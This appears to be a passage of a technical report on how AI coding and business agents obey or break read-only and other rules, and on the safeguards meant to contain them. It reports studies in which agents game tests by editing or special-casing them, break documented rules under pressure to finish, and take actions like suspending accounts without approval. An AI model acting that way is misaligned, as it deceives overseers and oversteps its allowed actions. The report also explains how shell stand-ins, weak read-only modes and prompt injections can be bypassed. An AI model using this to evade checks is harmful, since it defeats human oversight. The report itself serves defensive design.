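Restating a rule worked much better in a shorter test, where the model responded to a single request and could call tools. It complied 28% of the time with no rule, 73% with the rule at the start of the full history, and 32% after compaction. When the rule was restated immediately before the request, it complied 99.7% of the time. The inbox agents kept working long after their reminder, which may be why it helped them less. The gap between 73% and 99.7% also supports Gamage's point that distance weakens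 a rule even when it is still in the history.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar effect in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. A scripted request invited the agent to make a tool call that a rule prohibited, such as a purchase or a database command. No model made the call while the rule was in its context, but after compaction the models made it in 30% of episodes. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, and by 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as disabling audit logs. A rule like "do not write to this table" is therefore especially likely to be broken after compaction, because nothing in the model's training teaches it to avoid that table.

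The summaries in Chen's main test had a deliberately tight word limit. In a separate comparison, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones. Rules in the system message, which the software did not summarise, remained as effective as before, and reinserting the rule after each compaction brought violations back to zero. Behaviour after a rule disappears also depends on the model. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), two models received the same incomplete summary of a moderation task. One asked for approval, while the other suspended five accounts.

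Wang and colleagues propose a more general fix. A small model reads each user message and stores any lasting instructions in a separate list, which the software appends to every summary. The list kept between 90% and 95% of the constraints, though only 88% of action constraints, the type that matters most for writes. With the list, the agent is far more likely to see the rule but can still disobey it.

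### Stricter wording and pressure to finish

Better wording can make a large difference. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written specification. An agent can then pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognises a test and returns the wrong answer that test requires.

All four prompts in the comparison told the agent not to modify the tests. The loosest also asked it to pass them all. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to change the code to fit it. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% of tasks to 1%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from above 85% to 33%.

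The effect was much weaker on larger tasks with many files, where a strict prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a human helped more, reducing GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, although Opus 4.1's changed much less. A developer who writes a prohibition should therefore also tell the agent what to do when it gets stuck.

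Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, regardless of the prompt, but agents could still write code to fit a particular test. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also somewhat reduced honest performance.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 23 security puzzles to 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. The forbidden shortcuts were looking up published solutions and reading the answer from the test system. Both involve reading rather than writing, so the results are better evidence of obedience than of damage. With no rule, models tried a shortcut on 33.0% of tasks. This fell to 18.6% under a standard prohibition and 8.5% under a severe one that listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic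 failure. Eight models still passed at least one puzzle by cheating under the severe rule.

Opus 4.8's cheating rate fell the most, from 65.2% to zero. However, each model tried each of the 23 puzzles only once per prompt, and a model that cheats on 12% of such tasks would still complete 23 without cheating about one time in 20. These models also predate Claude Opus 5, which developers were using by July.

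Pressure to finish a task has the opposite effect. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with real files and databases inside sealed containers, on tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit, but the only records left to delete were under a legal hold. In another, it had to release software that lacked the required approval. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

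Across four models, agents broke the rule in 29.2% of runs. Lee and colleagues then added a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished, along with up to six reminders when it tried to stop. The violation rate rose to 58.3% overall, and from zero to 27.1% for the one commercial model in the study. Developers write such lines because they improve results on long tasks, and the agent software in this experiment already contained one. The Cincinnati lab's "be resourceful before asking" is a similar instruction.

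When a simulated user expressed trust, the three other models broke the rule in 65.3% of runs, little different from the 68.8% when they were left alone under the same pressure. When the user kept asking "are you confident in what you just did? Why?", the rate fell to 41.7%. These tasks are impossible by design, so the rates do not carry over to routine work. They do apply when an agent hits an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did with its credential mismatch.

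### Turning instructions into checks

Software can also enforce some of the written rules. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes a system that converts the instruction files developers write for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md, into executable checks:

1. A parser splits the file into a tree by heading, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" keeps its context.
2. A language model rewrites each instruction as a rule that makes sense on its own.
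3. A model sorts the rules into four groups: commands, code patterns, the structure of the project, and design principles that require judgment.
4. A coding agent writes a short Python program to check each rule in the first three groups. For design principles, it writes criteria for a reviewing model instead.
5. The system tests that the programs run and stores them in a file that developers can inspect and edit.
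6. While the coding agent works, the checks intercept its commands or examine its changes. If they find a violation, they report which rule it broke, and the agent can try again.

The system puts a folder of stand-in programs first in the shell's search path, so commands reach the stand-ins before the real programs. For example, VS Code's instruction file bans `npm run compile`. If an agent types that command, the shell finds the stand-in for `npm`, which checks the command and blocks it. The stand-in passes permitted commands on to the real program.

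Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 coding tasks from 12 projects, with up to five rounds of feedback. With ContextCov, the final code had no detected violations in 88.3% of tasks, compared with 67.0% when the agent had only the instruction file and 50.3% when another language model reviewed the work. Agents solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov's checks and 53.0% without them.

The compliance figures are biased towards ContextCov, because its own checks graded all three versions and only its agent had seen feedback from those checks. Some of the checks were also wrong. People reviewed 384 of the violations flagged in existing code and confirmed 82.8% of them. An agent can therefore raise its score partly by satisfying checks that don't match the written instructions.

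The stand-in programs are the most structural part of the system, since they run before the command and can block it regardless of the model's output. But they fail the worst-output test, because an agent can bypass them by calling `npm` by its full file path or changing the shell's search path. Sharma says the system is meant to guard against well-meaning mistakes and is not a security sandbox.

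The checks on code patterns and project structure are deterministic, but they examine changes the agent has already made to its working copy. They become structural only if a separate system rejects code that fails them. In the experiment, 35 of the 300 final versions still contained violations. Checks on design principles depend on a model's judgment each time they run and only produce warnings. Every check also depends on a model's judgment once, when the model translates the written rule into a check. ContextCov translates "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, which may not be what the developer meant, but the developer can read the resulting code and correct it before the agent starts.

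### Many chances to break a rule

A low violation rate can still add up over a long session. Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p each time it has the opportunity. It obeys with probability 1 − p. If the opportunities are independent, it obeys all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an agent obeys a rule 99% of the time, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in 100 opportunities is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent could break the rule no more than about once in 2,000 opportunities. None of these experiments is large enough to establish such a low rate for a single model and rule.

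Treating violations as independent is a simplification because one cause can affect many opportunities at once. If compaction removes a rule, the agent lacks it for the rest of the session. Suppose this happens in one session in ten, and the agent then breaks the rule 10% of the time but otherwise never does. The average rate is still 1%, but the violations are concentrated in fewer sessions than they would be if they were independent. About 10% of sessions with 100 opportunities contain a violation, and those sessions contain about ten each.

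The formula can also underestimate the risk. If compliance declines with length, as it did for Mistral, a value of p measured in short conversations is too low for long ones. A better prompt can lower p, but the risk still depends on how long the agent runs. If the agent's database account cannot write, p is zero for writes through that account, however long the session lasts.

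## What deployed protocols and tools enforce when they say read-only

Vendors use "read-only" to mean a label on a tool, an instruction to the model, a check in the agent's program, or a limit in the operating system or database. Only the check and the system limit can stop a write, because labels and instructions are just conventions. A vendor's documentation usually shows which of these it has built, though sometimes only in a list of exceptions.

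### The Model Context Protocol's hints

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and the client is the software on the agent's side. Since the protocol's March 2025 revision, a server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool.

| Hint | What it describes | Value if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | No |
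| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether a client can safely repeat a call with the same arguments | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | Yes |

Under the Model Context Protocol's defaults, a client should treat a tool without hints as one that may destroy data. The protocol's maintainers acknowledged in a March 2026 blog post that many servers ship without hints and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

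Clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but each client decides which servers to trust. The maintainers say most clients trust any server the user has installed.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, said in the original review that the information would be very useful if it were reliable, but wondered what a client could do with a label it knows it can't trust. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

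The maintainers argue that the hints are worth keeping because some servers deserve trust. A company that runs its own servers can rely on their labels when deciding which calls need confirmation. Software that enforces a policy can also weigh a hint alongside other signals, so the hint doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. But the maintainers write that hints "aren't enforcement" and that anyone who needs a guarantee should use sandboxing or network controls.

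The case for tool hints is strongest when they make a client more careful, because a server's operator gains little by falsely labeling a tool destructive. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only.

A false read-only label is dangerous because it may let a tool skip confirmation. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, by default asks the user to confirm even read-only MCP tools while it is planning. But Google's documentation for this feature, *plan mode*, includes a sample rule that waives confirmation for every tool labeled read-only, whichever server it comes from. A user who adopts that rule lets each server exempt its own tools by labeling them read-only.

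The same label can be part of a structural control if the server acts on it. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) tested the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server in July by running the server locally. The tool for creating repositories disappeared from the list, and a direct call to it returned an "unknown tool" error. The server's code filters out every tool that its developers have not marked with `readOnlyHint`. This filter applies regardless of what the model outputs, but a write tool mislabeled as read-only would stay in the list. Classmethod therefore recommends also giving the server an access token with narrow permissions, so that GitHub itself rejects writes the token doesn't allow.

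About 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, according to the maintainers' post, which doesn't give the number of users or the period. The figure doesn't measure how well the mode works, but it means most users get no protection from it. Safeguards that people have to switch on generally have this weakness.

Later revisions have not changed the hints. The changelog for the revision of 28 July 2026 lists dozens of changes, none of which concerns the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the current specification page, still requires clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. It only recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls, so a client that never asks anyone can still comply.

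Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, sets up a group to review several proposals for new hints, but the group can only make recommendations. One of its open questions is whether hints should be able to change between calls. This would matter for a raw SQL tool, which may read a table on one call and delete it on the next, so no fixed label can describe it accurately.

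### Planning modes in coding agents

Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent explores a project and proposes changes before making any. The modes look alike to users but rely on very different controls.

*What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (December 2025), a programmer's inspection of Anthropic's software, found that the mode was mostly a prompt. The program kept reminding the model that it was in read-only mode, but the programmer found no other enforcement. The tools for editing files were still available, and the model apparently used one of them to write its plan.

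Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes stronger controls. Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. Shell commands can also change files, so Claude Code handles them separately. By default, a second model called the classifier reviews them if the session supports Anthropic's "auto mode". Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command that isn't on a built-in list of read-only commands.

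Plan mode no longer blocks edits if the user started the session with "bypass permissions", a mode that skips nearly all checks, available but not turned on. In such a session, neither the classifier nor the user reviews most commands, though rules that deny a specific tool still apply. The programmer who inspected the software in 2025 habitually ran it with all permissions granted, so the inspection may describe this exception rather than plan mode's normal behaviour at the time.

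Codex separates planning from write protection. OpenAI documents the `/plan` command as a switch for "multi-step planning", and a reply in the forum thread *Plan Mode in Codex. Similar to Claude code* calls the approach "prompt-driven". OpenAI directs people to the read-only sandbox, a separate setting, if they want to plan without making changes.

The operating system enforces that sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and, by default, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the limits also cover programs Codex starts, such as Git or a test runner. Codex can still ask for approval to make an edit, and either the user or a reviewing model decides, depending on the settings. If the user sets approvals to "never" in this sandbox, Codex cannot ask and can only read files, but the same setting combined with full access removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

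OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also protects credentials. Secrets that a developer configures are available during environment setup, and the system removes them before the agent starts work. The agent therefore can't misuse them the way the PocketOS agent misused a stored token.

Gemini CLI's plan mode limits the agent to a subset of its tools for reading and searching, and prevents it from modifying any files except its own plans (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). A policy engine written in ordinary code enforces the restriction, although users can add rules that loosen it.

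Replit's *Plan Mode* describes a way to plan "without modifying your project's code or data" but doesn't explain what prevents modifications. When the user clicks "Start building", the agent switches to a mode in which it can write. Until Replit documents a mechanism, a cautious developer should treat its plan mode as a convention rather than an enforced restriction.

The table applies the worst-output test to these modes.

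| Mode | What stands in the way of a write | Result under the worst output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code plan mode | The program blocks edits; a classifier or the user reviews commands | Edits fail, but a harmful command runs if the reviewer passes it |
| Claude Code plan mode with bypass permissions available | Mainly the prompt | Most writes go through |
| Codex `/plan` alone | Apparently the prompt | Depends on the sandbox setting |
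| Codex read-only sandbox, approvals set to "never" | The operating system | Local writes fail; MCP tools are outside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI plan mode | The policy engine | Writes fail unless a custom rule or an approved MCP tool allows them |
| Replit plan mode | Replit doesn't specify | Unknown |

### What agents can still do in each mode

Testing one blocked tool doesn't show whether the agent can get the same result another way. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied this question for Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. For each of 13 configurations, they used the source code and experiments to work out which outcomes were possible and which participants (the main agent, the user or a reviewing model) had to cooperate.

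OpenCode could achieve the same 537 of the outcomes in its planning mode as in its normal mode, and neither mode required the user's approval for any of them. Planning mode restricts the agent's file-editing tool but leaves it an unsandboxed shell. Even OpenCode's "Explore" helper, which is meant to look through code, could achieve all 537 on its own.

Gemini's planning mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes drops from 552 to 76. Most of those 76 appear to be reads, since a read-only helper agent achieved about 69 outcomes in the same mode. Both products call the feature "Plan", but only Gemini's version substantially restricts what the agent can do.

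In Codex, the modes differed in who had to agree. With approvals on, 597 outcomes were possible. The agent could achieve 318 of them alone and needed a reviewer for the other 279, so the average number of participants required was

(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47.

With full access, all 599 outcomes were possible and the agent could achieve each one alone, so the average was 1. Full access added only two outcomes but raised the share the agent could achieve alone from 53% to 100%. A developer who compared only lists of what each mode can do would miss nearly all of this difference.

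These figures measure what is possible, so a configuration with a high score may rarely cause harm. Every outcome counts equally, from reading a file to wiping a disk. A reviewer that approves everything also counts as a full participant, so adding a careless reviewing model would improve the average as much as adding a strict one. Chen and colleagues may have missed some ways to reach an outcome, so the agents may be able to do more than the figures suggest. The study did not cover Claude Code, Replit or Codex's read-only sandbox.

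### Database roles, transactions, replicas and branches

A database can refuse writes itself, whatever mode the agent is in. There are four common ways to arrange this.

| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A role with only SELECT rights | Direct changes to tables through that account | Functions that write with someone else's rights; other accounts |
| A read-only transaction | Changes to ordinary tables, including those made inside functions | Later transactions; effects outside the database |
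| A replica | Any change to the live data through that connection | Very recent data; writes through other connections |
| A disposable branch | Changes to the original data while the agent experiments | Emails or payments sent from the copy; the later merge |

In read-only mode, the MCP server from Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, runs the agent's SQL as a database user without write permission. PostgreSQL therefore rejects a write even if the server fails to detect it. Supabase recommends read-only mode as the default, but the user has to turn it on in the server's address.

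Stored functions are the main gap in SELECT-only access. A SELECT can call a function, and PostgreSQL lets developers create functions that run with their owner's permissions instead of the caller's. If such a function updates a table, an account with only SELECT rights may make the same kind of hidden write described in the first section, changing data through what looks like a read.

A read-only transaction closes this gap, because PostgreSQL rejects the update regardless of whose permissions the function runs with. But an agent that writes its own SQL may be able to start a transaction that isn't read-only, as described in the first section. Using a role and a read-only transaction together therefore works better than using either alone.

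Google Cloud's *Create Cloud SQL for PostgreSQL read-only sessions* describes a stricter "locked" setting that blocks a chosen user from writing on all future connections. It also restricts certain functions written in C or built into the database, because PostgreSQL's own rules may not catch changes they make. An administrator must allow each function individually or install Google's list of functions that don't affect global state. The database then enforces the list, but if an administrator allows a function that makes changes, PostgreSQL may not catch them.

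A replica is simpler to reason about because it accepts no writes from anyone who connects to it, but its data can lag behind the live database. Replit, whose agent reads production data through a replica, warns that very recent changes can take a moment to appear. If a colleague ships a replacement for order 1042 just before the agent reads the replica, the agent may miss it and decide on a refund that the live data would have ruled out. A refund tool should therefore check the live record before it pays.

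A disposable branch is a copy of the database that the agent can change freely and then throw away. It suits work that can't be done by reading alone, such as testing whether a new table structure breaks the app. Replit's publish preview extends this to the whole app by using a temporary copy of the production environment. However, the app may still be able to reach services outside the copy. If the copy holds a working key for the email service, a test run could email real customers.

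Each of the four controls applies to only one connection or one copy, so a second credential may bypass it. Replit tells users to check their stored secrets for another database connection, such as one to Supabase, because the live app may be using that instead. Replit's restriction on its agent covers only the production database that Replit manages, so a database the developer connected separately needs its own restricted role.

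### Writes that happen twice

A read-only control doesn't prevent duplicate writes when the agent is allowed to write but its software repeats a write after a pause or a lost connection.

MCP's July 2026 revision shows how this can happen. The protocol no longer keeps sessions, so a server can't assume that two calls belong together. If a tool needs more information partway through, it returns a request for input, and the client then sends the original call again with the answer attached. Suppose a developer writes a tool that emails the customer about order 1042, asks a supervisor to approve the refund, and then pays it:

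1. The client calls the tool, as request 7.
2. The server emails the customer and returns a question for the supervisor.
3. The supervisor approves the refund.
4. The client sends the same call again, as request 8, with the supervisor's answer.
5. The server runs the tool from the top. It emails the customer a second time and pays the refund.

Nothing in this sequence breaks the protocol. The developer could prevent the second email by moving the sending step after the question. Alternatively, the server can attach a note of its progress to the question in step 2, and the client must return that note in step 4. The protocol carries the note, but the developer has to write the code that records that the email was sent and skips sending it the second time.

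A lost connection is harder to handle, because the client never receives the note. The previous version of the Model Context Protocol let a client reconnect and collect messages it had missed. The July version removed this feature, and a client must now resend an interrupted call as a new request with a new number. This rule doesn't mention `idempotentHint`, which by default marks a tool as unsafe to repeat. The rule may only mean that resending is the only way to get the result, but a developer who automates it for every tool will create duplicates. An optional extension lets a server give the client a handle for retrieving the result of a long task later, but the handle has to arrive before the connection breaks.

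An idempotency key prevents a retry from sending the email twice. The agent's software creates a key such as "order-1042-delay-notice" before the first attempt, saves it, and sends it with every retry. The mail service stores the key with the result and returns that result if the key arrives again. The request number can't serve as the key, because the protocol requires a new number for each request. The mail service should store the keys itself, because if the MCP server stored them and crashed after sending the email but before saving the key, it would send the email again on restart.

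Workflow frameworks save progress for the developer, but they can repeat a write when they rerun an unfinished step. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agent workflows, reruns a paused step from the top, so developers put a write after the pause or in a separate step, whose result the framework saves and reuses. Temporal, a system for running long tasks reliably, recovers from a crash by rerunning the workflow's code and filling in the recorded results of finished steps, which it calls activities. A workflow should make all its writes inside activities.

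Both frameworks enforce the reuse of saved results, so a completed and recorded email step doesn't run again when the workflow resumes. Temporal also raises an error if the rerun code produces different steps from those on record. The developer must put the email in its own step and supply the idempotency key. The key is needed because a machine can crash after the email leaves but before the framework records it. The framework then has no record of whether the email went out, and if it retries the step, only the mail service can prevent a duplicate.

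### Documented and actual behaviour

Documentation describes how a vendor intends a control to work, but it rarely includes how often the control fails. Neon, another PostgreSQL host, offered a read-only mode in its MCP server, but the code always set the read-only flag to "false", according to *Read-Only Mode Fix* (2026), a developer note from January. The filter that should have hidden write tools never switched on, so users whose login allowed only reading could still reach tools that created projects and deleted branches.

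GitHub's configuration guide, as Classmethod quotes it, calls read-only mode a "strict security filter" that takes precedence over any other configuration. But in *feat(http): enforce static CLI flags as upper bound for per-request filtering*, SamMorrowDrums proposed making the server enforce its read-only startup flag over HTTP, as it already did when running locally. The guide's description was therefore wrong for servers running over HTTP.

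Controls also change between versions while keeping their names. From version 2.1.212 to 2.1.217, Claude Code's plan mode asked the user about every command outside its read-only list, unless bypass permissions were available. In many sessions, the classifier now decides whether to allow those commands. A team that chose plan mode so that a person would review them may have lost that review in an update.

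A developer can test a control by requesting a harmless write and checking that it fails, as Classmethod did with GitHub's tool for creating repositories. The same test would have exposed Neon's fault immediately. The developer needs to repeat it after each update and for each way of connecting. A handful of refusals is weak evidence about a classifier, which might still let through one harmful command in a thousand.

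## Design arguments for agents that can propose but not write

The controls in deployed products mostly restrict agents that start out with write access. Another approach is to give the agent no write access, only read-only tools and one output channel for submitting proposals. A proposal is a typed description of a change, and it changes nothing by itself. An executor, which is ordinary code with no language model in it, checks the proposal's form, the agent's permissions, the current state of the data and the limits on such changes. If every check passes, the executor performs the write with credentials that the agent never holds.

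The argument for this design is that the model's mistakes can leave the agent only as proposals, and code can reject a bad proposal the same way every time. This holds if the agent has no other way to write to the target system and someone has written rules for identifying bad proposals. The second condition is much harder to meet.

### A refund as a proposal

In the case of order 1042, the support agent keeps its tool for reading orders. It loses the tools for refunds, emails and notes, and gets a single tool for submitting proposals. To refund the lost parcel, it submits this:

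| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `operation` | `refund` | Selects the rules that apply |
| `order` | `1042` | Identifies the order |
| `amount` | `8000` | In cents, so there is no decimal point to misread |
| `order_version` | `7` | A number that goes up whenever the order record changes |
| `reason` | "No carrier scan for nine days" | For people who read the log; no check relies on it |
| `expires` | `14:05` | The executor ignores the proposal after this time |

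The schema already limits what the agent can ask for. It has no field for an SQL statement or a bank account, so the agent can't use it to empty a table or pay a stranger. The executor then works through its checks:

1. **Form.** Every field is present and has the right type, and there are no extra fields.
2. **Expiry.** The time limit has not passed.
3. **Permission.** The executor's own records allow this agent to propose refunds for this customer.
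4. **Current state.** The live order record is still at version 7, the customer has paid, and nobody has refunded the order already.
5. **Limits.** The amount is no more than the customer paid, and no more than the $100 this agent may refund without a person.
6. **Write.** The executor calls the payment service with its own credential, records the result and returns a receipt to the agent.

This order roughly follows *Decision Intelligence Runtime (DIR)* (Huk, 2026), a design for agents that trade or run business systems. DIR also repeats the state check just before the write, in case the state has changed since the first check.

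| Proposal | Where it stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refund above | Nowhere | The customer gets $80 |
| The same refund with an amount of `800000` | Limits | No payment; the agent learns that the amount exceeds the price paid |
| An amount of "eighty dollars", no order version and an extra field, `force: true` | Form | No payment; the executor never looks up the order |

An O'Reilly article on the same design gives a similar example involving more money. A trading agent misreads 15.500 units of the cryptocurrency ether (fifteen and a half) as 15,500. It proposes an order worth about $40 million, and the executor rejects the order because it exceeds the $50,000 limit.

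The executor returns a reason with each rejection so that the agent can correct its proposal. Huk suggests ending the task after about three failed attempts, since a confused agent might otherwise keep submitting invalid proposals indefinitely at the owner's expense.

### Who chooses the idempotency key

The refund proposal has no field for an idempotency key because the executor should create the key. A model might change the key when it retries, as agents did in Li's experiments, and the payment service would then pay twice. It might also reuse an old key for a new refund, in which case the service would return the old receipt and pay nothing.

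*Designing Idempotent Write Operations for Business Agents* goes further and argues that no part of the key should come from the model's output, because the output can change even when the input doesn't. The article cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, with the model's randomness setting at zero, produced roughly 80 different answers.

The Decision Intelligence Runtime breaks this rule. Its key is

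SHA256(decision ID + step ID + parameters),

where SHA-256 is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint, and the parameters include the amount. O'Reilly's article explains why the formula leaves out the state of the world: if the market price moved between two attempts, the retry would get a new key and the system would buy twice. But the same objection applies to the parameters. If the agent reconsiders and proposes $79.99 on its second attempt, the key changes and the customer gets two refunds.

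*Designing Idempotent Write Operations* instead builds the key from the agent's run, the step and the tool name, and the executor stores a fingerprint of the parameters separately. If the same key arrives with a different amount, the executor reports a mismatch and pays nothing. This rule is better for refunds, but if the customer writes again the next day, a new run starts with a new key, and only the state check can catch the second refund.

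The two formulas are equally safe if the executor saves the accepted proposal and retries from the saved copy, because the model has no part in the retry. With either formula, the receiving service has to recognise the key. According to the article, Gmail, Slack and Jira don't, so the executor has to check whether the message or ticket already exists before it tries again.

### Older forms of the same split

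Command-query separation applies to single methods. Command Query Responsibility Segregation (CQRS) extends it to a whole system, with one model of the data for reading and another for making changes. To change data, a program submits a command to the second model. Huk treats the agent's proposal as a command of this kind, except that it is tentative. This difference is small, since a CQRS system can also reject a command.

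Operating systems have a similar split. An ordinary program can't write to the disk directly. It sends a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the system, which checks the program's permissions and writes the data. Fokou (2026), in *Parallax*, also cites OpenSSH, a program for remote logins. Its developers divided it into a privileged process and an unprivileged one, so that an attacker who takes over the unprivileged process still can't perform privileged operations.

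Huk acknowledges that the comparison has limits. An executor contains a model's errors without preventing them, just as a kernel protects files from a buggy program without fixing the program. The executor's job is also harder, because a kernel only has to check whether a program may change a file, while the shop wants to know whether it should refund this customer.

### Evidence behind the 2026 designs

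Huk arrived at the Decision Intelligence Runtime while building AIvestor, a program that trades a virtual portfolio. In early versions, the agent called the broker's interface directly. It tried to sell holdings it no longer had. One purchase based on a price of $100 went through 45 seconds later at $102. During an outage, the agent retried so often that it got its network address banned.

Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* describes the agent's side of the design, which it calls Responsibility-Oriented Agents. Each agent has a contract, a file of limits that the agent cannot change. An AI insurance agent with authority up to £10 million can propose cover for a £15 million property, but the executor will refuse the proposal and pass the case to a senior underwriter. Developers can adapt an existing LangChain agent by removing tools such as `db.drop_table()` and adding one called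 `emit_policy_proposal()`.

These are design proposals with very little testing behind them. Huk wanted an executor because of the trading mishaps, but doesn't report how the system performed with and without one, or how many bad proposals got through. Huk writes that AIvestor "proved" a language model can trade stocks without going broke, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a virtual portfolio with no published results. The Stack Overflow article reports no tests. The O'Reilly article describes a trading simulation, mainly to show how its records let an operator reconstruct a decision. All three texts present the same design, so their agreement isn't independent support.

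Other papers propose similar designs. *Faramesh* (2026) requires a deterministic check of every proposed action against a policy and the system's state. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) tests a prototype for cloud infrastructure on 10,000 simulated requests, 2,500 of them unsafe. Fixed rules rejected 2,325 of the unsafe requests. The other 175 broke no rule but came with a false reason, such as a request for an emergency shutdown because of high temperature when the temperature was normal. A second check caught the contradiction in all 175, so no unsafe request went through.

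The perfect score in He and Yu's test depends on which unsafe requests the test included. Each one either broke a rule or came with a false reason. A harmful request that breaks no rule and has a true reason would pass both checks, but the test included no such requests.

In their measurements, checking added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model takes seconds to produce a proposal. Huk concedes that the design is too slow for high-frequency trading, but language models are too slow for that as well. Human approval takes far longer than any of the automatic checks.

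Fokou's evaluation of Parallax comes closest to the worst-output test. It bypasses the model and sends harmful tool calls straight to the checking component, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The default settings blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, so about three got through, and the strictest settings blocked all of them. The checking component is only partly deterministic, because it handles most cases with fixed rules but passes difficult ones to trained classifiers and a language model. The architecture prevents the agent from executing anything itself, but the verdict on a difficult case still depends on a model's judgment.

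In both prototypes, the people who designed the checks also assembled the attacks. The results show that the mechanism works on the cases its designers thought of, but provide little evidence about the cases they missed.

### Shells, stray credentials and results the agent needs

He and Yu's guarantee depends on mediation, which they enforce by giving credentials that can make changes only to the executor's side of the system. A general shell bypasses this restriction if it can reach a stored key, as it could at PocketOS.

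Users often give agents a way to act without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command, or allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can itself run any command.

An agent can keep its shell if nothing the shell can reach is able to write to external systems. GitHub takes this approach in Agentic Workflows, a service that runs agents on code repositories. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the agent works in its own container behind a firewall, while separate containers hold the keys for MCP servers and the model provider. Most of the host machine's files are visible to the agent but read-only, and empty folders hide the sensitive ones. The agent can still compile and test code.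 GitHub admits to a trade-off between security and usefulness, because coding agents need broad access to compilers, scripts and project files.

The same service is a working example of the proposal pattern. Under GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), the agent's job has no write permission. The agent's requests go into a file. After the agent exits, a separate job with write permission checks the requests and carries them out. The owner decides which operations to allow and how many, for example at most three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run.

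Delaying writes until the agent exits causes problems when a task depends on the result of an earlier write. For example, an agent may want to open an issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) and then mention its number in a comment, but the issue has no number until it is created. GitHub lets the agent use a temporary ID in both requests, and the job that later makes the writes replaces it with the real number.

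A placeholder works when the agent only needs to refer to a result, but not when it must know the result before choosing its next step, such as whether the payment service accepted a refund. The executor should then carry out each proposal as it arrives and return the receipt. The agent loses little by this, but if it discovers a problem with a later write, the earlier ones are already final.

### Plans made before reading untrusted text

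An executor doesn't stop hostile text from influencing what the agent proposes. Suppose the customer's email contains a hidden line also asking for a refund on order 1043, which the customer received without trouble. This is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in data that the agent was only meant to read. If the agent obeys, the proposal for this second refund may pass every check.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In one of their patterns, plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For example, an agent asked to send John Doe today's schedule plans to read the calendar and then email him. A malicious calendar entry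 can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the text of the email.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a further safeguard, in which software checks the finished plan against fixed security rules before any of it runs. A plan that fixes only the names of the tools isn't enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant whose plan contains only `find` and `mv`, the commands for finding and moving files, which an injection could use to move private files to a public drive.

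The pattern makes agents less flexible, to a degree that depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little, because the right sequence of actions rarely depends on what the emails say. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more. It can still write a query and present the result, but it can't check whether the data is sufficient and try another query if it isn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss because they doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current class of language models can offer reliable guarantees.

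### CaMeL and the cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, turns the plan into a program. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how it works:

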